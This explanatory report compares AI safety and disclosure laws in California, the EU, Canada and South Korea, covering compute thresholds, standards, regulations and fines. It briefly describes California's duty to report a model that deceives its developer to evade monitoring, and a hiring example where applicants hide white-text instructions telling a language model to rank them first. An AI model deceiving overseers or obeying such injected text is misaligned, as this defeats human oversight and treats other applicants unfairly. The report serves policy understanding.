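# Risk Mitigation and Disclosure Duties for AI Developers: What Compliance Requires and Why the Details Were Left to Regulation

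## The duties in outline, and who can fill in the details

AI risk-mitigation and disclosure laws require companies that build or sell artificial intelligence to look for the harms their systems could cause, reduce them, and tell the public or a regulator what they did. The European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law since the start of 2024. Most of these laws state the duties in general terms and leave the details to someone else.

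California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, leaves developers to decide most of the details of how they handle biological weapons risk. The act covers the risk that a model gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making such a weapon. Under its text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, the largest developers must publish a document describing how they approach "applying mitigations" to risks of this kind. The statute lets each developer choose its own tests, which could be a written exam in virology or a trial in which amateurs attempt laboratory work with the model's help. The developer also defines how well the model has to do before the result is too dangerous. If the model does that well, the developer decides whether it is enough to train the model to refuse, or whether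 to also remove papers on pathogens from the training data and check who its customers are. It also decides what part outside assessors play, if any.

### The five duties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. All nine included a written safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. All but one also covered the security of the model, and many required incident reports. If the framework and its publication count as one duty, five duties recur: to assess risk, mitigate it, secure the model, write and disclose a safety framework, and report incidents.

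The agreement is less independent than it looks, because CSIS traces it to the same companies, researchers and civil-society groups advising lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic. CSIS regards the shared measures as a minimum common denominator. That the same measures recur is better evidence that developers will accept them than that they would make a model safe.

Assessing risk means finding out what a model can do and what people could do with it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers (the EU's word for developers) of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools and to document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. The duty can also cover models that nobody outside the company uses. California requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including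 the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Mitigation covers any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data early on, or later monitor accounts for suspicious use or restrict who gets access to a capability. Because these measures have a cumulative effect, the hard question is usually which combination is enough for a given test result.

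Lawmakers tend to list security separately from other forms of mitigation. This makes practical sense because a trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or access limits. Article 55 extends the security duty to the physical infrastructure around the model, and California's version covers insiders as well as outside attackers.

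Disclosure under the US state laws relies on two documents. The frontier AI framework is a standing account of how the developer assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks across its models. The transparency report accompanies each new model and, for large developers, summarises what the assessments found. Readers can compare the report with the framework to see whether the company did what it promised.

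California and the EU both require developers to report certain incidents. In California, a developer must report a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives theCompany to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. European providers must report a wider range of incidents, which CSIS says includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment.

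### Publishing, and telling a regulator in confidence

A developer may owe information to the public, to its business customers or to a regulator, and the audience affects how much it can safely write down. California requires both public and confidential disclosure. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites. They send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The legislature exempted these summaries and incident reports from the public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. From 2027 the public is to get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

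The EU relies more on confidential disclosure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, providers must be ready to give technical documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. They prepare separate documents for companies that build the model into their own products. The public receives a summary of the content used in training. Regulators must keep confidential any information they obtain under Article 55, including trade secrets.

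Publishing information and reporting it to a regulator both have drawbacks. Anyone can check a published claim, including employees who know it to be false, but rivals and attackers can read it too, so developers have good reasons to disclose little. A regulator can receive the dangerous details, but the public then depends on that regulator having the staff and expertise to understand them. As a compromise, California lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow, and keep the full version for five years.

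### Training compute as a threshold

Most lawmakers have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models carry the heaviest duties. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

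Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train notable models, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That is about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025, exceeds both at roughly 4.6 × 10^26. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that a training run costs about $10 million at the European threshold and $100 million at the American one. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected, and guessed that the French firm Mistral had already passed the European threshold. Epoch's estimate for Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25, is just above that threshold, which is consistent with his guess. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch had identified 33 models above the European threshold.

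*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for counting the operations used in training, even though the worry is what a model can do. Compute correlates with capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before release, whereas test results come later. Outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially verify it without seeing company secrets. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall mainly on companies with the resources to meet them. The three US states reserve their heaviest duties for developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which fits the California legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

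Outside verification is harder than the third reason suggests. When developers publish too little, Epoch estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can move a model across a legal threshold. Epoch's list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, while CSIS, drawing on Epoch's data as of May 2026, counts the same model above it.

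Compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Developers now add a stage of training that teaches a model to reason through problems step by step, and each operation spent there can add more capability than one spent on the first, general stage. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for the general stage. Adding the two together in a law will tend to understate the capability of the newest models. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before release, but they would use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. By that standard, the European threshold was already too low in 2025.

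The EU's training compute threshold is only a rebuttable presumption. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that a model will reach it, and may argue in the same notice that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties do not apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

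### The layers of law, and which of them bind

The two thresholds differ in who can change them. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission is to amend the 10^25 figure by "delegated acts" when technology makes it outdated. That provision is an enabling clause, through which a legislature gives an agency power to make binding rules on a stated subject without passing a new statute each time. In California, the Department of Technology may only recommend a new definition each year, which takes effect only if the legislature enacts it.

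The power to update a threshold does not guarantee that it will be updated. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

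Below statutes and delegated regulations come several kinds of document that do not bind by themselves.

| Layer | Who writes it | Does it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Yes |
| Delegated regulation | Government or agency, under an enabling clause | Yes, within the limits of the clause |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies | No, unless a law or contract makes it binding |
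| Code of practice | In the EU, expert drafters with industry and other groups | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance |
| Guidance | Usually the regulator | No, but it indicates how the regulator will enforce |

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes standards as "voluntary, but decisive". They are decisive because they affect who bears the burden of proof. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation, once the Commission has checked such a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to disprove compliance. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance itself.

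A code of practice carries no such presumption. Providers of the most capable models may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are formally weaker still. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers take some risk by ignoring them.

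Voluntary guidance can also become legally binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if the document's requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Once a developer declares that it will follow the designated document instead, departing from it violates the California statute, even if the guidance is not binding at the federal level.

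### Precise rules and open-ended standards of conduct

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a precise rule. A law against driving faster than is safe in the conditions is an open-ended standard of conduct, which is different from a technical standard. Drivers can check whether they are obeying the rule by looking at the speedometer. The standard also applies to someone driving at 45 on ice, but that driver may not learn exactly where the limit was until a court decides the case.

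AI laws mix precise rules with terms that require judgement, sometimes within one duty. Californian developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, while Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The Californian deadlines also depend on judgement, because for a deceptive model the clock starts only when the company discovers behaviour that "materially" increased the risk of catastrophe. Summaries on internal use are due quarterly, but the developer may substitute another "reasonable" schedule of its own.

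The duties tend to be precise about who is covered and when a document is due, but they leave open what developers must do. Article 55, for example, requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity but gives no measure of adequacy. Someone has to define that measure before an engineer can act on the requirement.

### Who can supply the details

The government can fill in the details itself through regulations, as in South Korea's law and a Canadian bill. The EU left them to standards bodies for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit, and to expert drafters for general-purpose models. California left them to the developer, which writes its own framework and is then legally required to follow it. The last option is an outside auditor, and Illinois has made independent audits compulsory.

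One legal regime can draw on several of these parties. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, says the three state laws look deliberately coordinated, since California's provides for disclosure by developers, New York's for an oversight office and Illinois's for the audit.

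## Canada and South Korea: details left to government regulations

Canada and South Korea drafted AI laws that left the government to decide most of what companies would have to do. Canada's bill went to Parliament in June 2022 and lapsed in January 2025, before the government had published any of the regulations the bill depended on. South Korea's law passed in December 2024, and the president signed its main regulation the day before the law took effect in January 2026.

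### The Canadian bill, clause by clause

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the third part of Bill C-27, which also contained two privacy statutes. Scassa (2023), a professor of information law at the University of Ottawa, writes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that AIDA surprised many people because the government had not consulted the public about it.

The bill covered businesses that design, develop, supply or run AI systems in trade between provinces or with other countries. Most of its duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, defined as those that met criteria "established in regulations". In a debate recorded by openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament asked "When will we know what the bill means?" after reading out that definition.

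*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the original duties, which were set out in clauses 6 to 12. Each of these clauses referred to regulations.

| Clause | What a company had to do | What regulations would supply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Control how it anonymises data and uses the result | The measures |
| 7 | Assess whether its system is high-impact | The criteria and the method |
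| 8 | Identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | The measures |
| 9 | Monitor whether staff follow the mitigation measures and whether they work | The measures |
| 10 | Keep general records of all this, with reasons for the clause 7 assessment | The form of the records, and any extra ones |
| 11 | Publish a plain-language description of the system | The time and manner, and any extra content |
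| 12 | Notify the minister "as soon as feasible" of actual or likely material harm | The meaning of "material harm" and the form of the notice |

Clause 11 was the most usable as written, and a company could have drafted most of the required web page without waiting for regulations. The page had to describe how the company intended people to use the system, what kinds of content, decisions or predictions it produced, and which mitigation measures were in place.

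Clause 8 covered the mitigation measures themselves, in much less detail. The bill defined the two risks, harm and biased output. Harm meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss to an individual. Biased output meant a decision or other output that disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act. But the clause contained no tests, error rates or required safeguards, and the bill left even the meaning of "justification" to regulations. The government later gave the example of a lender, whose system could consider income, even though income often correlates with race, but could not use proxies for race as signs of creditworthiness. A lender would still have had to guess how large a gap in approval rates it could justify.

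The bill was more specific about fines for offences. Breaking any of clauses 6 to 12 was an offence, and a company could be fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. A company could avoid conviction by proving it had exercised due diligence. The bill also provided for administrative penalties for breaches that did not warrant prosecution, but it left the amounts, procedure and appeals to regulations.

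Only the bill's separate criminal offences were complete without regulations. One of them would have punished anyone who released an AI system that caused serious harm, if they knew it was likely to do so or were reckless about whether it would. The offence carried a maximum prison sentence of five years less a day. The bill set no start date, so even this offence could not have applied until the cabinet ordered it into force.

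### Ottawa's reasons and timetable

In early 2023, the Canadian government published a companion document defending its decision to leave the details to regulations (archived in AGORA, a public database, as *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*). The government argued that regulations could specify precisely which systems needed regulating, fit with foreign laws such as the EU's, and change as the technology advanced. It also wanted to reassure researchers and companies who feared inflexible rules.

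The government planned for the first regulations to take effect two years after the bill passed. It would spend six months consulting on what they should contain, twelve months drafting them and three months on further consultation, with three more months before they took effect. It expected the duties to start no sooner than 2025, and planned to concentrate on education and voluntary compliance in the initial years after that.

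The companion document gave companies some idea of what to expect. It listed several types of system that interested the government: hiring and credit screening, biometric identification, online recommendation systems, and systems critical to health and safety. It also gave examples of measures for each stage of a system's life. A designer might first ask whether AI was appropriate for the task, a developer might document its datasets and models, and an operator might log the system's output and intervene when necessary. But the government said only that these measures "could apply", so a company that adopted all of them could not have been sure it was complying.

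The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman described unease among members of Parliament and the public that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill". In *AIDA companion document overview and questions* (2023), he dismissed the government's reply as an "information and marketing document" that left the fundamental criticisms unanswered.

Scassa called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque" and particularly objected to the government's claim that this made it "agile". In her account, agile regulation depends on a regulator that experiments, measures the results and adjusts. Such a regulator might run a sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test products under relaxed rules. AIDA created no independent regulator. The minister of industry, who was also responsible for promoting Canada's AI industry, would enforce the law and make some of the regulations. A new AI and Data Commissioner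 would help the minister, but would be an official of the same department and have no security of tenure.

The government's own timetable supports her, because it allowed two years for the first regulations, which is not an obviously quick way to keep up with AI. She also warned that parts of the law might never take effect, citing Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, whose right for individuals to sue was still not in force 12 years later. She recommended scrapping AIDA and starting again with a proper consultation.

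### What the 2023 amendments fixed

The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a long set of amendments to the committee studying the bill in November 2023. His department, ISED (2023), acknowledged in the accompanying letter and guide that parliamentarians and outside groups had most consistently asked for more clarity.

The largest improvement was to the definition of a high-impact system. The amendments replaced the missing criteria with a list of seven uses in the statute itself:

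- decisions about employment, including hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and with what priority
- biometric identification without consent, and assessment of behaviour or state of mind from biometric data
- moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices already regulated elsewhere
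- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- police work

The cabinet could change the list by regulation after considering factors such as how severe the effects were and whether another law already dealt with them. ISED pointed out that Canada's laws on hazardous products and the transport of dangerous goods already worked this way. This weakens one of the government's original arguments, because the government could have put a list in the bill from the start and still updated it as the technology changed.

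The amendments also divided the duties by role. The original bill had applied one set of duties to anyone "responsible" for a system, and developers had worried about having to answer for what happened after they sold it. Under the amendments, a company supplying a high-impact system had to assess the system's likely effects, test whether the mitigations worked and write an operating manual. The company running the system had to oversee it and collect feedback from users. It also had to investigate if it had reason to suspect serious harm or a failure of the mitigations. If it confirmed the problem, it had to report to the Commissioner and stop the system until it had fixed the mitigations. According to ISED, this included near misses in which only luck or outside intervention prevented harm. The amendments did not define "serious harm", but ISED gave death and bodily harm as examples.

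Developers of general-purpose systems, a category that would include large language models, had to meet nine requirements of their own before release. Eight still referred to regulations. These covered data, impact assessment, mitigation, human oversight, a public description, detectable output, an outside assessment of compliance and, as a catch-all, "all measures prescribed by regulation". The ninth was to test whether the mitigations worked, with no indication of how well they had to work. Some of the eight did include specific duties. For example, developers had to make their "best efforts" to ensure that the public could recognise generated text, images, audio and video, using free software if necessary. ISED chose that wording because watermarking was still technically immature.

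A developer would therefore have known much better which subjects to work on, but little more about how much work was enough. The amendments gave the Commissioner stronger powers to decide this case by case, including by entering premises, copying data and testing systems during an audit. This partly addressed Scassa's criticism, although the Commissioner remained inside the department and the minister kept the power to order a company to correct a breach.

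### The bill's death and what followed

Bill C-27 was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the prorogation of Parliament. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and any government bill that has not passed, so C-27 lapsed after more than two and a half years in Parliament. Under the government's timetable, the duties would not have taken effect until late 2025 even if Parliament had passed the bill immediately after the November 2023 amendments.

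Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025. Solomon soon said he wanted to emphasize regulation less and the economic benefits of AI more. Parliament has since returned to the subject through a study of AI's impact in Canada by the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs.

AIDA's duties never bound any company. Canadian businesses that use AI remain subject to general laws, including those on product safety, privacy and discrimination. Federal departments also follow a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions, which predates the bill.

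### The South Korean statute

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The law both promotes and regulates the AI industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024; roughly, "a new prelude to the AI era") lists support for research, training data and AI data centres alongside the safety provisions. The ministry is responsible for both promotion and regulation, an arrangement Scassa objected to in Canada.

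Unlike AIDA, the Act had a fixed start date, which gave the government a deadline for writing the regulations. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 (KLRI, 2025), and it was to take effect a year later.

Three groups of duties applied from that date, as Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported in the Korea Herald:

- **Transparency.** Under Article 31, a company must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI. It must also label generated content, with a clearer disclosure for realistic fakes.
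- **Safety.** Article 32 applies to AI trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and send the results to the minister.
- **High-impact AI.** Article 34 covers AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as health care, hiring and loans. Companies must manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep documents to show that they have done so.

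South Korea's statute was firmer than AIDA on who was covered, because it listed the sensitive areas itself. But it did not set the compute threshold or provide a method for carrying out the safety duty. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis published by an association of privacy professionals, found "scant detail" in the statute on the scope of the duties and on which company in the supply chain each applied to.

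In South Korea, two kinds of delegated regulation were to supply the missing details: a presidential enforcement decree and more technical ministry notices, called *gosi*. The ministry would also issue non-binding guidelines.

### A decree signed with a day to spare

The ministry started work on the decree in January 2025. The US International Trade Administration (2025) told American exporters to expect the regulations in the first half of that year, but the work took longer. The ministry presented a draft in September under the slogan "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The formal consultation ran from 12 November to 22 December.

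Two days after the consultation closed, the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). That left little time to consider objections, although the ministry had already collected views on the September version. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*), and it took effect the next day. Companies could prepare from the drafts, but they had only one day to work from the final text before it took effect.

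The decree set the threshold for the safety duty at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, the same figure as in California. According to BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a software industry association's comments to the ministry, the AI must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. A developer can check the compute condition from its own training records, but the other two require judgement, so a model such as Grok-3, which passes the compute threshold on Epoch AI's estimate, is not automatically covered.

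The decree lets companies label AI-generated content with a mark that people can see or hear, or with one that only machines can read. A company that chooses the machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once that AI generated the content. For realistic fakes, the disclosure must be clear enough for people to recognise.

The accompanying guidelines place the labelling duty on businesses that provide AI services, not on their users, according to Chambers' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry*, which reviews the final version. The company that offers an image generator therefore has a labelling duty under the Act, but an illustrator who draws with it does not. The ministry also varied the labelling requirements by type of service.

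The ministry's long guideline for companies that supply or use high-impact AI, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, goes through the Article 34 duties one at a time. It includes a form for the safety documents that companies must keep, a self-assessment checklist and a worked example about recruitment.

### The safety notice, still a draft in August 2026

The decree defines which models the safety duty covers, but Article 32 leaves the method of compliance to a ministry notice. On 24 August 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, BSA was still commenting on a draft of the notice. The fixed start date had pushed the government to finish the decree just in time, but not the notice. In the meantime, developers had the statute, the decree and a non-binding guideline.

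The draft would make the duty much more concrete. When adding up compute, a developer would have to include all operations related to training, such as data preparation and fine-tuning, but could leave out those that did not "substantially contribute" to performance. It would have to tell the ministry about a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. After that first report, it would have seven days to describe its immediate response and 15 days to submit a full account of the cause, the extent of the damage, the steps taken to remove any remaining risk and its plan to prevent a repeat.

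BSA, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, objected to much of this. One of its better arguments concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model using just under 10^26 operations, and a customer's fine-tuning pushes the total past that threshold and counts as a "substantial" change. Under the draft, the customer would take on the whole safety duty, including for risks from the original training, which it may know very little about. The original developer would have no duty under Article 32. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, so the problem should be limited to models already close to the threshold. But the draft did not define a substantial change, which leaves companies that fine-tune those models unsure whether they are covered.

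BSA also complained that the definition of an incident was too broad. It included violations of fundamental rights, which in South Korea's constitution extend to privacy, property and the choice of occupation. BSA argued that companies might report trivial errors to be safe, or assess fewer risks so that they had less to report. It asked the ministry to count only severe, concrete harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That definition would be easier to apply, but it could exclude a serious case of discrimination, even though Article 32 was written to cover fundamental rights.

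The association mainly asked the ministry to wait. In March 2026 the ministry had set up a group of experts to consider changes to the Act. BSA expected the group to examine whether compute was still the right criterion and whether the duty should apply to models or to the systems built from them. Companies that prepared for the notice might have to start again if the Act changed. Yet eight months earlier, in its *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)* (2025), BSA had repeated its call for more detail so that companies could comply more predictably. The two positions are compatible, because companies want rules that are both specific and stable, but the ministry could not provide specific rules quickly while also waiting for the Act to settle.

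### Fines and the grace period

The South Korean Act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about US$20,000, for companies that fail to tell users about AI, fail to appoint a required local representative or disobey a ministry order. A developer that neglects the safety duty would therefore be fined only if it refused a ministry order to correct the problem. The amount is negligible for a company able to train a model with 10^26 operations. The Canadian bill would have allowed fines hundreds of times larger, though it described the duties in much less detail.

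The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It refused requests to suspend the duties themselves, Yoo reported, so companies have had to comply since January 2026. Delaying fines is reasonable because companies received the final decree a day before it applied. But it also means that the law's early record will provide little evidence of whether penalties make companies comply.

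IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, a commentary on the draft decree, was harsher, arguing that the government had made the law's regulatory side largely symbolic by delaying the consequences and narrowing the reach. As evidence of the government's priorities, it pointed out that the National AI Committee, the main body overseeing the law, had gained the word "Strategy" in its name. The legislature made a similar change to the Act itself in an amendment that KLRI (2026) dates to 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. The name is weak evidence about enforcement, but the small fines and the grace period support the criticism more directly.

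### One duty under both laws

Both laws would have covered a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, and required it to manage the risk that the software discriminates. But the company would have learned what that duty required at very different times under the two laws.

When the Canadian government introduced AIDA in June 2022, the company could not tell whether its hiring software counted as high-impact or, if it did, what measures it would have to take against biased output. In early 2023 it learned that the government was interested in hiring software. The November 2023 amendments would have put employment decisions on the statutory list of high-impact uses and required the company to test its mitigations. The company still did not know what kind of test would be acceptable, or how large a difference between groups of applicants it would have to correct. The government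 was to settle both points in regulations, but the bill died before it could do so.

In South Korea, the company knew in January 2025 that hiring was a listed area and that it would need a risk-management plan, a way to explain its results, and human oversight. If it was unsure whether its product counted as high-impact, it could assess that itself or ask the government to confirm, according to *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim. A year later, it also had the ministry's form to fill in and an example from its own line of business to follow.

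By contrast, the developer of a very large model knew in January 2025 that it would have to identify, assess and mitigate risks if its training compute passed a threshold that the government had not yet set. By the time the Act took effect, the government had set the threshold at 10^26, and the developer could check its training records against it. The developer still had to wait for the notice to get binding rules on how to do the assessment.

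## The EU's high-risk systems: duties waiting for technical standards

South Korea's safety duty for the largest models took effect before the ministry had finished the notice on how to meet it. The EU had a similar problem with its duties for high-risk systems and postponed them. The first were to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would explain them were late. In July 2026 the EU moved the start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

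### What the Act itself requires

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described this method, known as the New Approach, in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Manufacturers that meet the requirements put the CE mark on their products. The AI Act applies this method to software.

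Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements. Under the amended text, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider of a high-risk system must:

- manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life (Article 9)
- train and test it on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible (Article 10)
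- write technical documentation before selling it (Article 11)
- build it so that it logs events automatically (Article 12)
- supply instructions that explain its abilities and limits (Article 13)
- design it so that people can oversee it and stop it (Article 14)
- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

Some of these requirements leave little for a standard to add. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. A system that identifies people remotely from biometric data must log when each use starts and ends, and two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 9 is much vaguer. It requires measures that reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment or how to measure acceptability.

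### How a standard gets its legal effect

The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies the EU recognises. Both are private associations of national standards bodies. Experts in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write the drafts. National bodies then collect public comments in a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote on the final text. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and it covers only the requirements that the standard covers.

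The Commission's reviewers use a checklist that shows how specific a standard should be. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests should be reproducible, and the requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. After the Commission cites a standard, a national government or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

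Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver, including when they miss a deadline. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write them, because it valued the consensus among industry and other groups that standards reflect. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Until then it might issue guidance, which would help companies plan but would not give them the presumption.

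### "Appropriate" accuracy for a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts some systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, as this one does.

Article 15 requires the software to be appropriately accurate and to stay so throughout its life. It must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and must withstand attempts to manipulate it. The company must tell customers in the instructions how accurate the software is and which metric it used. Article 9 requires the company to test the software against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance, which makes it harder to pick a pass mark that the software has already met. But neither article gives a metric or a threshold for hiring.

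A standard would first have to define accuracy. If 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 are qualified, software that rejects everyone is right about 900 of them, so it is 90% accurate but useless. A better test would count how many of the 100 qualified people the software missed, and how many of the people it recommended were unqualified. The standard would also have to say who counts as qualified. If that were based on recruiters' past decisions, software would score well by copying their biases. Job performance could be used instead, but it is known only for the people who were hired.

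The instructions must also describe the software's performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". Suppose the company's test includes 20 qualified women and the software misses four of them. The measured miss rate is 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. A standard could set a minimum number of test cases and the largest acceptable difference between the miss rates for women and men. To calculate the same figures by ethnicity, the company would need sensitive data about applicants. The amended Act allows it to use such data to detect and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work.

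Robustness and cybersecurity need separate tests. An applicant's rank should not change much because their CV is in a different file format or contains a typing error. Some applicants may also hide instructions in white text that tell a language model to rank them first. Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model fail, but a tester would still need a list of attacks to try and a limit on how often they may succeed.

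Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists three standards on measuring accuracy that were in preparation in July 2026. One covers computer vision, another language processing, and the third classification and recommendation. The last two look relevant to ranking written applications. The vision standard had already been through public consultation, but would matter to this company only if its software also analysed images or video. The classification standard has "performance measurement" in its title, so it may explain how to measure accuracy but leave the company to decide how much accuracy is enough.

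The Act provides for cases where a company has no standard to follow. Under Article 17, a provider must run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. If harmonised standards do not cover a requirement, these procedures must include the company's own means of meeting it. The hiring company would therefore choose its metrics, record its thresholds, run the tests and put the results in the instructions. It would have to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after putting the product on the market.

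Providers of hiring software also assess their own conformity, without an outside certifier, so the first outsider to question the company's threshold may be a customer or a national authority after the product is on sale. Without a standard to rely on, the company would have to prove that the threshold was appropriate.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. This gave the drafters more time, but they had to work from a law that legislators were still changing. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

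The drafts also had problems of substance. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them for the Commission. They mainly found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

The standards bodies also could not simply adopt the best-known international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because its purpose and concept of risk differ from the Act's. International management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still sell software that treats applicants unfairly.

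In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by giving delayed drafts to a small drafting group and allowing some standards to go straight to publication, without a final vote, if national bodies approved them at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, so a standard could be published with a flaw that a commenter had already pointed out. The law firm CMS reported that some of the drafters expected the faster process to seriously harm standardisation.

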